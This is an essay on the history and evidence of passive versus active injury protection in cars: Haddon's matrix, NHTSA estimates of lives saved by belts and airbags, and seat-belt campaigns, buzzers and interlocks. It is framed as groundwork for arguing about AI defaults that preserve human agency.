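# Passive Protection and Behavior Change in Injury Prevention, and the Case for Agency-Preserving AI Defaults

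## Passive and active protection, and the Haddon matrix

Injury prevention is the branch of public health that tries to reduce harm from crashes, falls, fires, poisonings and similar events. Since the 1960s, leading researchers have held that protection built into a product or place (an airbag, a household fuse) generally works better than a measure that depends on people taking care. That view bears on the newer question of whether developers should build AI systems to protect human agency, a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on their own judgment.

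The harm considered here is gradual disempowerment. The hypothesis is that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. An agency-preserving default is AI behavior that stays in place unless someone changes it and is meant to keep users judging, deciding and learning for themselves. The founders of injury research wrote about bodies and physical force, so applying their rule to AI is an extrapolation. How far it applies depends on the rule's content and the reasons behind it.

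### Injury as damage by energy

In the first half of the twentieth century, many health officials attributed injuries to chance, and people who did study them mostly looked for a careless person. In 1917, as a volunteer in the Royal Flying Corps in Canada, the inventor Hugh De Haven was the only survivor of a midair collision, and he finished his service collecting the bodies of other casualties. According to *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015), he came to believe that engineers could have removed many of the causes of death he kept seeing. In the 1930s he began to investigate on his own. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied head injuries in hospital patients who had fallen, and then calculated the forces on the body in eight falls he had found in newspaper clippings. His paper on people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet appeared in 1942.

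A single survivor of a 100-foot fall is enough to support De Haven's argument that speed at impact does not by itself determine the outcome, although eight clippings cannot show how often people survive such falls. The stopping distance also matters. Leaving air resistance aside, a body that falls from height *h* and stops over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *h/d* times gravity. Someone who falls 100 feet averages 400 G if they stop over three inches and 50 G if the ground gives by two feet, though the speed at impact is the same.

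Deliberate tests supported the same conclusion. On December 10, 1954, John Stapp, an Air Force physician, rode a rocket sled up to 632 miles per hour and stopped, properly strapped in, within 1.4 seconds. He suffered no permanent injury, according to Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 10, 1954* gives the force as 40 G, while Reichhardt (2010), in *The Human Crash Test Dummy*, gives 46.2 G. An even stop from that speed in 1.4 seconds would produce about 21 G, so both figures are presumably peaks.

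William Haddon, the public health physician who in 1966 became the first head of the federal highway safety agency, built on De Haven's work. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), he concluded from that work that most vehicle occupants who died in crashes would have survived, often unhurt, in cars that packaged them properly. He inferred this from what the human body can withstand; estimates of lives actually saved came later.

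The field still lacked an agent in the epidemiologist's sense, a cause without which the damage cannot happen. John Gordon had noticed in 1949 that injuries vary by season, place and population much as infections do, but he thought the agent was an object, such as a glass-paneled door. The psychologist James Gibson corrected this in a 1961 publication, arguing that only an exchange of energy can injure a living body, and that the energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues date Gibson's conclusion to 1959 in *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, but cite the 1961 publication.) Haddon reached essentially the same view three months later without having read Gibson. In Haddon's terms, energy causes a crash injury as the parasite causes malaria, and the moving car carries the energy as the mosquito carries the parasite.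 Drowning and some poisonings fit less neatly, so he added agents, such as water and carbon monoxide, that interfere with the body's normal energy exchange.

Defining the harm as energy reaching a body too fast had a large practical effect, because it made preventing the crash only one of the ways to prevent the injury. Baker and Haddon compared a car's occupants to a vase in the mail, which nobody ships on the assumption that the carrier will never drop the box. They also thought talk of "human error" hid other remedies. When a driver fails to see a car coming from his right, people blame him, though a building near the corner may have blocked his view, or his own car may have given him a poor one. For these reasons, the aim shifted from preventing accidents to reducing injuries.

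### The matrix and the strategies

The Haddon matrix is a table for finding such remedies. Its rows are the phases of an injury (before, during, after) and its columns are the person, the vehicle or product, and the environment. Filled in for a car crash, with examples mostly from Baker and Haddon and from Sleet and colleagues, it looks like this:

| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
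| Before the crash | Alcohol, fatigue, driving experience | Brakes, tires, the driver's field of view | Road curvature, speed limits, barriers between cars and pedestrians |
| During the crash | Belt use, bone density | Airbags, padding, a steering assembly that cushions the driver | Guardrails, signposts that yield when a car hits them |
| After the crash | Age, frailty | Fuel tank integrity | Emergency phone access, training of ambulance crews |

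The division into cells is not always tidy. Baker and Haddon list crash-resistant fuel systems under the crash, whereas Sleet and colleagues put the fuel tank in the last row. Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* splits the environment into physical and social columns, a division Haddon described as common. The matrix in *A life course approach to injury prevention* lists seat belts twice, with their presence under the vehicle and their use under the person. Both entries are needed because a belt must be fitted and worn to protect anyone, whereas an airbag only has to be fitted.

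Sources disagree about when the matrix originated. SafetyLit, a website on injury research, gives 1970. Sleet and colleagues cite a paper from March 1972, "A logical framework for categorizing highway safety phenomena and activity". The earliest paper in Haddon's own list of references for the matrix is *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma*, from August 1968. Haddon's *The Precrash, Crash, and Postcrash Parts of the Highway Safety Program*, from February 1968, already contains the elements of the matrix. It divides the problem into the three phases and sorts precrash conditions into driver, road and vehicle. The 1970 date may come from confusion with "On the Escape of Tigers", a different paper, about strategies, that Haddon published in May of that year.

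Haddon preferred the strategies to the matrix, and called them "in many respects more satisfactory". There are ten in his final version, which covers hazards of every kind, and they fall into five groups:

- Keep the hazard from existing, or make less of it: ban the production of a dangerous drug, lower vehicle speeds, take lead out of paint.
- Prevent or slow its release: bolt mine roofs, fit brakes and shutoff valves.
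- Keep it away from people by time, distance or a barrier: walkways over roads, evacuation, surgeons' gloves, childproof closures.
- Alter the hazard or the person so that contact does less damage: breakaway roadside poles, immunization.
- Limit and repair the damage once it has begun: rescue, reattaching severed limbs, rehabilitation.

Haddon was explicit that both tools help people see the options but are not a formula for action. He and Baker did insist that the size of a cause should not decide where the effort goes. They thought alcohol was probably the most important human factor before serious crashes. But changing drinkers' behavior isn't necessarily the best use of money, because an airbag or a good guardrail protects people whether the trouble began with a drunk driver, a blowout or ice on the road.

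### Passive and active protection

Haddon dated his use of the terms "active" and "passive" to the early 1960s. In 1974, he and Baker defined passive protection as "measures that do not require individual cooperation in order to be effective", and active protection as measures that do require it. In their example, a city protects residents passively when it purifies the water supply, but relies on an active measure when it requires them to boil their own water.

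The measure in that example is active even though residents are required to follow it, because each household still has to light the stove. Baker and Haddon's dimension is how much the protected person must do, which is separate from whether that person may decline.

The distinction between active and passive protection is a matter of degree. Haddon described "active" measures as ones that need much action from individuals and "passive" ones as needing none, with many measures falling in between. Vaccination is one of these, since people have to turn up for the injection but don't have to keep changing their behavior afterwards. For this reason, Haddon preferred it to keeping children away from swimming pools during polio epidemics. Electrical safety is almost wholly passive, relying on insulation, fuses, circuit breakers and high-tension wires placed out of reach.

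Haddon was not neutral about passive protection. By 1974 he was president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and in his 1980 paper he attacked carmakers for resisting automatic crash protection. When he and Baker praised the airbag, their evidence came from field tests, years before it became standard equipment. The case for ranking passive protection first therefore needs support from other sources.

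### Persuade, require, protect automatically

The best-known statement of the ranking is in *Prevention of Injury*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report *Injury in America*. It names three general strategies: persuade people to protect themselves, require them to by law or administrative rule, or protect them automatically through the design of products and surroundings. The chapter concludes that legal requirements will generally be more effective than persuasion, and that automatic protection will be the most effective.

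One reason is that fewer people take a precaution when it requires more effort or more frequent repetition. The National Academies illustrate this with child poisoning. A manufacturer can sell a toxic substance in containers too small to hold a dangerous dose, which requires nothing of parent or child. The National Academies judged this method "most likely" to prevent deaths. A childproof closure works only if somebody puts it back on. People sometimes left closures off, but closures had still greatly reduced fatal poisonings, and this is the best-supported part of the example. Telling parents to lock the cabinet after every use did the least.

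The other reason, which they treat as fundamental, is that the people most at risk are the hardest to influence. Teenagers wore seat belts less often than adults, with or without a law. People with high blood alcohol also wore them less often than others in several countries with belt-use laws. Drivers who kept driving after losing their licenses were more likely than average to be in fatal crashes. Even at a well-baby clinic, intensive efforts failed to get mothers to move knives and matches out of small children's reach.

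Optional protection saves fewer lives when the people most at risk are less likely to use it. The percentage reduction in deaths equals the protection's effectiveness multiplied by its users' share of the deaths that would occur without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a seat belt halves the risk of dying and 80 percent of occupants wear one. If wearers and non-wearers ran the same risks, deaths would fall by 40 percent. If the non-wearers would instead account for 40 percent of deaths in the absence of belts, belts could prevent only half of the other 60 percent, and deaths would fall by 30 percent. An equally effective device that protected everyone would reduce deaths by 50 percent. The National Academies give this selective non-use as the reason belt-use laws typically saved fewer lives than the known effectiveness of belts would predict.

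The ranking is a generalization, and the same chapter gives exceptions. About half of motorcyclists wore helmets voluntarily, and almost all did under a helmet law. At that rate of use, a legal requirement works nearly as well as automatic protection, probably because police can easily see whether a rider is wearing a helmet. An in-school program had reduced pedestrian injuries among children, so persuasion sometimes works too. Persuasion may also be the only option where no one has developed an automatic protection and laws cannot regulate the behavior.

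The middle strategy also groups mandates on manufacturers and builders with mandates on the individuals at risk, though the two differ greatly in how much people have to do from day to day. One of the chapter's examples of required behavior change is a rule that all new buildings have smoke detectors. The builder has to comply with that rule, and the family that moves in later gets a detector without having decided anything. This makes the measure far more passive for the family than a belt-use law is for a driver.

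### Five measures on two scales

The common measures for protecting car occupants come apart clearly once effort and compulsion have separate columns.

| Measure | What the occupant must do | Who or what compels the occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Nothing | No one; any mandate falls on the manufacturer |
| Seat belt, with no law | Fasten it on every trip | No one |
| Belt-use law | Fasten the belt on every trip | The police and courts, under a mandate on individuals |
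| Belt reminder | Fasten the belt on every trip | No one, though the light and buzzer are a nuisance |
| Interlock | Fasten the belt before the car will start | The car itself |

Only the airbag is passive. The other four put different amounts of pressure on people, but all of them depend on someone buckling a seat belt. The interlock is the most likely to be mistaken for passive protection, because it is built in and works automatically. But it only keeps the engine from starting until the driver acts, and drivers can get around it. Baker and Haddon report that in early results, about half the drivers of cars with starter interlocks wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without them. Requiring manufacturers to install interlocks would therefore still leave the public with an active protection. An active measure can also be made passive. The National Academies' examples of automatic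 protection include a seat belt that wraps itself around the occupant, which removes the one step that people skip.

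## What built-in protection has achieved

Cars are a good place to test whether passive protection beats active protection, because nearly every car on American roads now has both and the United States has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety* (Kahane, 2015), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used that census to estimate that vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. But more than half of those lives depended on somebody fastening a belt or a child seat, so the total doesn't straightforwardly show that passive protection works better.

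### How the equipment works in a frontal crash

When a car hits a rigid barrier at 30 or 35 miles per hour, the front bumper stops at once. The passenger compartment keeps moving at close to its original speed for about 50 milliseconds while the sheet metal ahead of it crumples, then takes another 50 to 75 milliseconds to stop. People without belts don't slow down with it, and they hit the steering assembly or instrument panel at nearly the car's original speed. De Haven's point about stopping distance applies here. The crumpling metal gives the compartment room to slow down, but unbelted occupants get little benefit from it. Engineers call slowing down along with the car "ride-down", and the steering column, the belt and the airbag each give the occupant more of it.

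Until the late 1960s, the steering column was essentially a rigid pole fixed to the car's front structure. A frontal crash pushed it up and back toward the driver, and it did not give when the driver's chest struck it. In the 1967 and 1968 model years, manufacturers of passenger cars replaced the pole with tubes that slide into one another. A sliding section in the engine compartment keeps front-end damage from pushing the steering wheel back. A second section, on the driver's side, collapses against a crushable mesh or similar device, which limits the force on the chest. The federal test allows up to 2,500 pounds of force on a dummy torso moving at 22 feet per second. Kahane notes that this limit may suit a healthy adult's chest but be too high for an older person's. The driver doesn't have to do anything for the column to work, and most drivers have probably never heard of it.

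The belt ties the occupant to the car's structure, so the person slows with the car. With a lap belt and no shoulder strap, the upper body folds forward and the force concentrates on the abdomen. In the back seats of cars, lap belts cut deaths in rollovers by 76 percent, mostly by keeping people inside, but had no net effect on deaths in frontal crashes. Manufacturers later added pretensioners, which pull in the slack when a crash begins, and load limiters, which let out webbing before the strap presses too hard. Kahane estimates that the two together lower a belted front occupant's risk of death by a further 12.8 percent in cars and minivans, with a wide margin of error (2.6 to 23 percent). Both devices work automatically, but only for someone who has buckled up.

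An airbag has to be full before the occupant reaches it. Sensors detect the deceleration, a control module fires the inflator, and the bag fills within the first 50 milliseconds. Vents then let the gas out as the person sinks into the bag, so they stop over a longer distance. Early airbags inflated at 200 miles per hour or more, fast enough to kill some children and adults who were too close. Frontal airbags generally don't deploy in side impacts, rear impacts or rollovers, and they don't keep people from being thrown out of the car.

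### Protection that prevents the crash

The steering column, the belt and the airbag belong in the middle row of Haddon's matrix because they act during the crash. Electronic stability control belongs in the top row. If a car starts to turn too sharply in a left-hand curve, the system briefly brakes the right front wheel to straighten it, and it may also reduce engine power. Unlike antilock brakes, an older technology that works only when the driver presses the pedal, stability control can act without the driver doing anything, so it is fully passive even though it acts before a crash.

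To measure the effect of stability control, Kahane compared car models in their last three model years without the system and their first three with it. His control group was fatal collisions between vehicles on dry roads in which the driver of the studied model was not at fault, since stability control should make little difference in those crashes. Cars without the system had 353 fatal crashes that began with a rollover and 1,437 crashes in the control group. Cars with it had 98 and 986. The ratio of rollover crashes to control crashes fell from 0.246 to 0.099, a reduction of 60 percent. For light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans), the reduction was 74 percent.

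Other fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by less, 31 percent for cars and 45 percent for light trucks, and fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists did not change significantly. Buyers did not receive the system at random, but the comparison is between vehicles of the same model. The effect is also largest in crashes that begin with a loss of control, which is some reassurance that the system caused it.

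### Separating the device from its user

Measuring the effect of an active protection is harder, because the people who use it differ from those who don't. Early studies compared injury rates among belted and unbelted people in crashes, and estimated that lap belts reduced deaths or serious injuries by anywhere from 35 to 78 percent. But people who buckle up tend to drive more carefully and have milder crashes. Some uninjured people may also have falsely said they wore belts. Both problems would make belts seem more effective than they are.

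NHTSA now relies on double-pair comparison, a method Leonard Evans introduced in 1986. It uses a second person in the same car for comparison, so the severity of the crash has little effect on the result. In the crashes Kahane examined for lap belts, where neither front occupant wore a belt, 18,990 drivers and 20,707 passengers died, a ratio of 0.917. Where only the driver wore a lap belt, 177 drivers and 274 passengers died, a ratio of 0.646, which is 30 percent lower. Averaged over drivers and passengers, front-seat lap belts cut deaths in cars by 27 percent. Modern three-point belts cut them by 45 percent.

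The same method showed that airbags save fewer lives than NHTSA first predicted. In 1974, the agency predicted that they would cut the risk of death by 32 percent for someone without a belt, and in 1977 it raised the figure to 40 percent. Airbags had protected dummies in barrier tests at 35 miles per hour, so NHTSA assumed they would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes up to that speed. Before a new rule in 1984, two analysts separately reviewed about 800 deaths of unbelted front-seat occupants. They concluded that an airbag would probably not have helped in 72 to 77 percent of them, because people had hit the side of the car, been thrown out, or died when the compartment collapsed. NHTSA then lowered the bottom of its range to 20 percent. In actual crashes, airbags have cut drivers' deaths by about 12 percent overall, and by 29 percent where the main impact was straight ahead.

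The best-known passive protection achieved less than a third of what the agency expected in 1977. It still saves thousands of lives a year, but the case for ranking it above seat belts rested partly on that overestimate.

### Kahane's model

Kahane's totals come from combining such estimates. Consider 1,000 drivers killed in head-on crashes with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology and with no one wearing a belt. The energy-absorbing steering column reduces deaths in these crashes by 12.1 percent, so 879 drivers would still have died. If they had also worn three-point belts, which reduce the remaining risk by 42 percent, 510 would have died. Airbags reduce the risk to belted drivers by another 25.3 percent, which brings the number down to 381. The calculation is:

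1,000 × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 381

The three devices together save 619 drivers. Kahane works backward from the 381 deaths, because the census records only people who died. He first estimates how many deaths there would have been without the newest technology. For example, if belts halve the risk in some type of crash, 100 deaths among belted people imply that belts saved another 100. Kahane calls this a "leap of faith" because nobody can identify the individual survivors.

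The order of the steps affects how many prevented deaths are credited to each device, but not the total. If the airbag were counted before the belt, and each kept the same percentage effectiveness, the airbag would prevent 25.3 percent of 879 deaths rather than of 510, leaving fewer for the belt to prevent.

| | Belt first, then airbag | Airbag first, then belt |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with 1960 technology and no belts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
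| Saved by the steering column | 121 | 121 |
| Saved by the belt | 369 | 276 |
| Saved by the airbag | 129 | 222 |
| Deaths remaining | 381 | 381 |

Neither column is the correct one, because many of these drivers would have survived with either device alone, and there is no fact about which one saved them. Fixed percentages are also a simplification, because airbags help unbelted drivers somewhat more than belted ones. Kahane's order is chronological, which fits the evidence because NHTSA measured each technology in cars that already had the earlier ones.

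The total assumes that everything else would have stayed the same, with people driving as much and in the same way. Kahane points out that if deaths had kept climbing toward 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, and some of the 613,501 would have lived anyway. The model also depends on accurate records of whether the dead were wearing belts.

Another worry is that NHTSA was evaluating its own standards. The National Academies warned in 1985 that few organizations can judge their own activities objectively, and recommended keeping such research separate from the agencies responsible. Several facts reduce this worry but don't remove it. NHTSA invited public comment on the study in the Federal Register's *Technical Report* notice of February 2015. It has also published unfavorable findings, such as the poor record of rear lap belts in frontal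 crashes, and the model excludes any technology without a statistically significant effect on deaths.

### How many lives depended on a buckle

Sorting the 2012 estimates by whether someone has to fasten the device gives a result that Haddon's ranking would not lead one to expect.

| Technology | Lives saved in 2012 | Must someone fasten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | Yes |
| Child and booster seats | 357 | Yes |
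| Frontal airbags | 2,930 | No |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 2,407 | No |
| Side structure, padding, and side and curtain airbags | 1,512 | No |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | No |
| Safer instrument panels and head-impact padding | 1,350 | No |
| Stronger door locks, latches and hinges | 1,127 | No |
| All others, including brakes and windshield bonding | about 1,090 | No |

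Belts and child seats account for 15,842 of the lives saved, or about 57 percent. The division between built-in protection and protection that people must use is slightly rough, because the belt total includes some automatic belts. Better brakes also need a driver to press the pedal, though this requires no new habit.

The 57 percent also depends on the order in which Kahane removes the technologies. NHTSA officially estimates that 12,174 more people would have died in 2012 if nobody had buckled up and the vehicles had stayed as they were. Kahane's figure is higher because he first removes airbags, stability control and other recent technologies, which leaves more deaths for belts to prevent. With the official figures, belts and child seats would account for about 45 percent of the 27,621. Either way, belts saved far more lives than any other single device, and airbags came second.

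Seat belts saved these people through both engineering and behavior change, since manufacturers had to install the belts before anyone could be persuaded to wear them. The figures therefore don't show that behavior change beat engineering. The passive devices together also saved nearly 11,800 lives in 2012. From 1960 to 2012, steering assemblies saved about 80,000 people, and frontal airbags, which arrived much later, saved about 43,000. The figures do count against the stronger claim that a measure which depends on people acting must do less good than one that doesn't.

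### The use rate at which a belt matches an airbag

A seat belt's effectiveness applies only to wearers' share of the deaths expected without belts. If wearers and non-wearers run the same risk, that share is the use rate, *u*. If non-wearers are *r* times as likely as wearers to be in a crash that would kill an unprotected person, the share falls to *u* / (*u* + *r*(1 − *u*)).

Over all types of crashes, Kahane gives an effectiveness of 45 percent for the three-point belt in cars and 14 percent for an airbag when the driver wears no belt. If belt wearers and non-wearers run equal risks, a fleet with belts but no airbags does as well as a fleet with airbags in which nobody wears a belt when the belt use rate is 14/45, or about 31 percent. If non-wearers run twice the risk, belts need a use rate of about 47 percent to match the airbags. The factor of two is only an illustration, but the evidence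 that belt wearers drive more carefully implies that the required rate is above 31 percent.

| Use rate | Deaths prevented by belts, equal risks | Deaths prevented by belts, non-users at twice the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent |
| 31 percent | 14 percent | 8 percent |
| 47 percent | 21 percent | 14 percent |
| 86 percent | 39 percent | 34 percent |

The first row is close to the situation early airbag advocates faced. Surveys from 1977 to 1979 found only 3 to 7 percent of front-seat passengers wearing belts. At those rates, airbags alone would have prevented at least four times as many deaths as belts alone, even at their actual effectiveness of 14 percent. If airbags had been 40 percent effective, as NHTSA predicted in 1977, belt use would have had to reach 89 percent to prevent as many deaths. Advocates could reasonably regard the airbag as clearly the better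 choice at the time.

By 2012, belt use had reached 86 percent, and the comparison had reversed. Non-users would have had to run almost 14 times the risk of users for the airbag alone to save as many lives as belts. Therefore, neither passive nor active protection always saves more lives. A weak device that covers everyone can save fewer lives than a strong one that covers most people, and the ranking can change within a generation as habits change.

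Making an effective device automatic can make it less effective. Some cars of the late 1980s and early 1990s had an automatic shoulder belt and a separate lap belt that people had to fasten by hand. Kahane estimates that this combination reduced deaths by 32 percent, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary three-point belt. One likely reason is that many people left the lap belt undone. In a North Carolina survey, under a third of those wearing the shoulder belt also fastened the lap belt, though over two-thirds did in Michigan.

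Seat belts and airbags can be used together. A belted driver with an airbag has a 51 percent lower risk of death than an unbelted driver without an airbag. The airbag also gives some protection to drivers who don't buckle up, and this benefit is more distinctive because campaigns and laws have the most trouble reaching those drivers.

### Vehicles and everything else

Occupant deaths per mile traveled fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. Kahane attributes a 56 percent reduction to vehicle technology and a 57 percent reduction to everything else. Each reduction applies to the risk left by the other, so 43 percent of 44 percent, or about 19 percent, of the original risk remains.

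Each of these near-equal numbers mixes passive protection with behavior change, so they don't show which did more. The vehicle side includes the effect of rising belt use, which is a change in behavior. "Everything else" is whatever remains after dividing out the vehicle effect. It includes drunk-driving laws, but also highways, faster ambulances, a smaller share of young drivers, the movement of people toward cities, and guardrails, which are as passive as airbags. Kahane made no separate estimate for behavioral programs other than those that raised the use of belts and child seats, because NHTSA had no comparable set of effectiveness estimates for them.

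Vehicle risk and the risk from everything else also fell at different times. The risk from everything else fell mostly between 1965 and 1975, as the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years and many of the Interstate highways opened. From 1983 to 2012, the vehicle risk index (1955 cars = 100) fell from 87 to 44, while the index for everything else (1960 = 100) fell only from 51 to 43. Drivers may still have improved, since the share of deaths involving alcohol-impaired driving fell from over 40 percent to 31 percent over roughly the same period. Kahane thinks other trends, such as more older drivers and more travel in outer suburbs, hid gains of this kind.

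Even effective vehicle protection spreads slowly, because regulators need time to see that it works, manufacturers need time to build it in, and owners have to replace their old cars. The first federal standards took effect in 1968, yet the vehicle risk index was still above 90 in 1975. In 2012, every new car and light truck had stability control, but only about a fifth of those on the road did. The one abrupt improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws got millions of people to wear seat belts that had been in their cars for years. A change in behavior can spread much faster than a new device when the hardware is already in place.

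### Later estimates and automatic braking

According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, well above Kahane's estimate of 27,621 for 2012. Part of the increase presumably came from cars with stability control and side airbags replacing older ones, although the two estimates may not cover the same technologies. Like Kahane's, the newer total includes seat belts, so it doesn't show how many lives passive protection alone saved.

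*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) puts the cost of built-in protection from 1968 to 2019 at just over $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, in 2019 dollars. Most of the benefit is the value placed on lost quality of life, which is open to dispute, but the economic benefits alone came to $3.7 trillion. The analysis attributes 63 percent of the net benefits to NHTSA's requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers supplied voluntarily.

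Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, could build on the record of stability control. Automotive Fleet reports a Consumer Reports projection that equipping every vehicle in the United States with automatic braking, lane departure warning and blind spot warning would prevent about 11,000 road deaths, and that pedestrian detection would prevent another 800. The history of airbag predictions is a good reason to discount this forecast until crash data confirm it. The forecast also combines two kinds of protection, since automatic braking acts by itself while the two warnings help only if the driver responds.

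Built-in warnings can change what people do, at least for a while. Kahane reports that in a 2011 survey of 6,103 vehicles, model year 2004 to 2007 vehicles with pressure sensors in their tires were 56 percent less likely to have a badly underinflated tire than vehicles of the same age without a warning system. The effect was weaker in the oldest vehicles, possibly because the sensors' batteries had run out and owners had not replaced them. NHTSA had not yet analyzed whether these warnings prevented crashes.

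### Outside cars

Built-in protection also appears to reduce some other injuries, but the evidence is less precise. The National Academies credited childproof fences with reducing pool drownings and childproof closures with reducing fatal poisonings. They gave no effect size for either, so neither can be compared with the belt or the airbag. They also asked for research on which barriers work best and how to get more people to use them. Use rates matter here too, because a fence protects children only if the household has one and keeps the gate closed. A window guard depends less on daily habits because, once installed, it can keep a child from falling without a parent having to remember anything.

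Removing the hazard is simpler still. Many schools stopped using trampolines after research showed how often they caused spinal cord injuries, and the injuries declined. Boating deaths per 1,000 boats also fell after new standards required boats to float better and to have personal flotation gear within reach, but the National Academies said that nobody knew whether the standards were the cause. The standards also combined passive protection, the boat's own buoyancy, with active protection, such as life jackets, so the overall death rate cannot show how much each contributed.

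## Campaigns, reminders, interlocks and laws for seat belts

American carmakers have had to install seat belts since 1968, but in 1981 only about 11 percent of drivers wore them, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. Belt use is now above 90 percent. Over those decades, governments and safety groups tried advice, buzzers, a device that kept the engine from starting, and laws. Each was meant to get people to buckle up, so seat belts allow an unusually direct comparison of different kinds of pressure. The comparison is imperfect because belts also became more comfortable, and nobody has separately measured how much that helped.

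### Advice

The best-controlled test of persuasion used a cable television system designed for marketing studies, with two cables serving the same community. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) reported it in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages on safety*. They first surveyed drivers whom observers had seen with and without seat belts, to learn how the two groups differed. They then showed messages about seat belts on only one cable and compared belt use among drivers from households on each. Both sets of households had the same roads, police and local news, so higher use among those on the first cable would have suggested that the messages worked. The researchers found no significant difference, although the messages were professionally made and aired many times. Baker and Haddon estimated that showing them nationally would cost about seven million dollars.

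Several of the researchers, including Haddon, worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and a null result suited his case for passive protection. The design makes it hard for wishful thinking to produce such a result, and the finding is more credible because people with no obvious stake in airbags kept finding much the same thing.

In *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, Fleischer (1972) of the University of Southern California evaluated a 1971 campaign that sent announcements to selected radio and television stations. After 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews, he concluded that the announcements had little effect on belt use or attitudes. The stations ran them as public service announcements, so perhaps too few people saw or heard them.

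*Promoting the use of seat belts* (1980), by the Wessex Positive Health Team, reports that a six-month program of multimedia campaigns in Wessex, in southern England, reached a large share of the community, with television making the most impression. Front-seat belt use nevertheless stayed at around 35 percent. It rose by up to 5 percent immediately after the campaigns, but only women drivers sustained the increase.

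Repeating the message did not help much either. *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages* (Waller, Li and colleagues, 1983) divided volunteers in North Carolina into six groups. Four groups received a message about the risk of a crash and the value of belts, and the other two received one about exercise and the heart. Each volunteer then telephoned 15 times to hear the message again. Observers recorded whether the volunteers were wearing belts as they drove in and out of the meeting site, and the messages made no detectable difference. The groups were small (the researchers had hoped for about 40 people in each), so the study could have missed a modest effect. The belt messages do seem to have changed what some people thought, since those who received them became more likely to name accidents as a major health problem.

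A few campaigns did better. In Oakland County, Michigan, belt use among drivers rose from 18 to 21 percent during a local campaign in the late 1960s, though use among passengers did not change. In the 1970s, a car industry group spent nearly a million dollars on advertising in southeast Michigan, and belt use rose by 4 or 5 percentage points. The highest rate the Transportation Research Board records for campaigns of this era is 36 percent, in Sweden in 1974, after three years of publicity combined with incentives.

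*Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports the most favorable modern result. The trial randomly assigned 218 young adults who didn't always wear a seat belt to either six weeks of automated text messages or a control group. At the end, 41 percent of those sent the messages and 20 percent of the control group reported always wearing one. This large difference counts against the view that persuasion never works, but it rests on self-reports collected when the messages stopped. The 1970s campaigns faced a harder test, because observers looked into cars to see whether people were wearing belts.

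### Buzzers and the 1974 interlock

NHTSA turned to devices in the car as a stopgap. From January 1, 1972, manufacturers had to provide either passive restraints for frontal crashes at up to 30 miles per hour or a reminder system, and nearly all chose the reminder. If the driver put the car in gear while someone in the front was unbelted, a light flashed and a buzzer sounded for at least a minute. Drivers soon found they could silence the buzzer permanently by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so it couldn't retract.

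The starter interlock, which NHTSA required on all 1974 models, was meant to prevent those tricks. The engine would start only after the driver and front passenger had sat down and then pulled out or fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) compiles three sets of observations of drivers with each device.

| Cars observed | No device | Buzzer and light | Starter interlock |
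|---|---|---|---|
| Rental fleets, before the interlock rule | 23 percent | 49 and 51 percent, in two versions | 56 percent |
| 138 sites in six metropolitan areas | 23 percent | 25 percent in 1972 models, 28 percent in 1973 models | 59 percent |
| 19 cities | No figure | 28 percent | 67 percent |

The second row comes from *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (Robertson, 1975), which contains the fairest test of the buzzer. Only some 1972 models had the buzzer, so Robertson could compare cars of nearly the same age with and without it. Belt use differed by 2 percentage points. An earlier IIHS study of privately owned cars had also found no significant effect.

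In rental cars, by contrast, the buzzer appeared to double belt use, probably because people don't bother to disable a device in a car they will return in a few days. A third of the drivers in each group told the researchers that they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. NHTSA therefore had a warning before it introduced the interlock. The rental study, the only one the agency is known to have funded beforehand, had tested the device on people with little reason to disconnect it.

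The interlock roughly doubled belt use in private cars at first, but the effect faded as owners disconnected it or found ways around it. Automotive Fleet reported a survey from a few years later in which 29.2 percent of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1 percent in 1976 models, which had no interlock. The surveys may not have covered the same places, so the fall from 59 or 67 percent to 29.2 percent is only approximate. Still, most of the gain had disappeared by the time the cars were a few years old.

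The interlock caused "widespread outrage" that reached every member of Congress, according to The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011). The House voted against the requirement in late 1974, and Congress then prohibited NHTSA from requiring either interlocks or continuous buzzers. Some of the anger was about details that a longer trial could have caught. For example, drivers could not idle the engine or drive slowly along a driveway without buckling up, and the belts of the time were uncomfortable. But people also objected to being forced to wear belts, even though the mandate legally applied to manufacturers. In a 1978 national survey, respondents preferred a government requirement for automatic crash protection, by two to one, to policies that made them wear belts, whether through a device or a law with fines.

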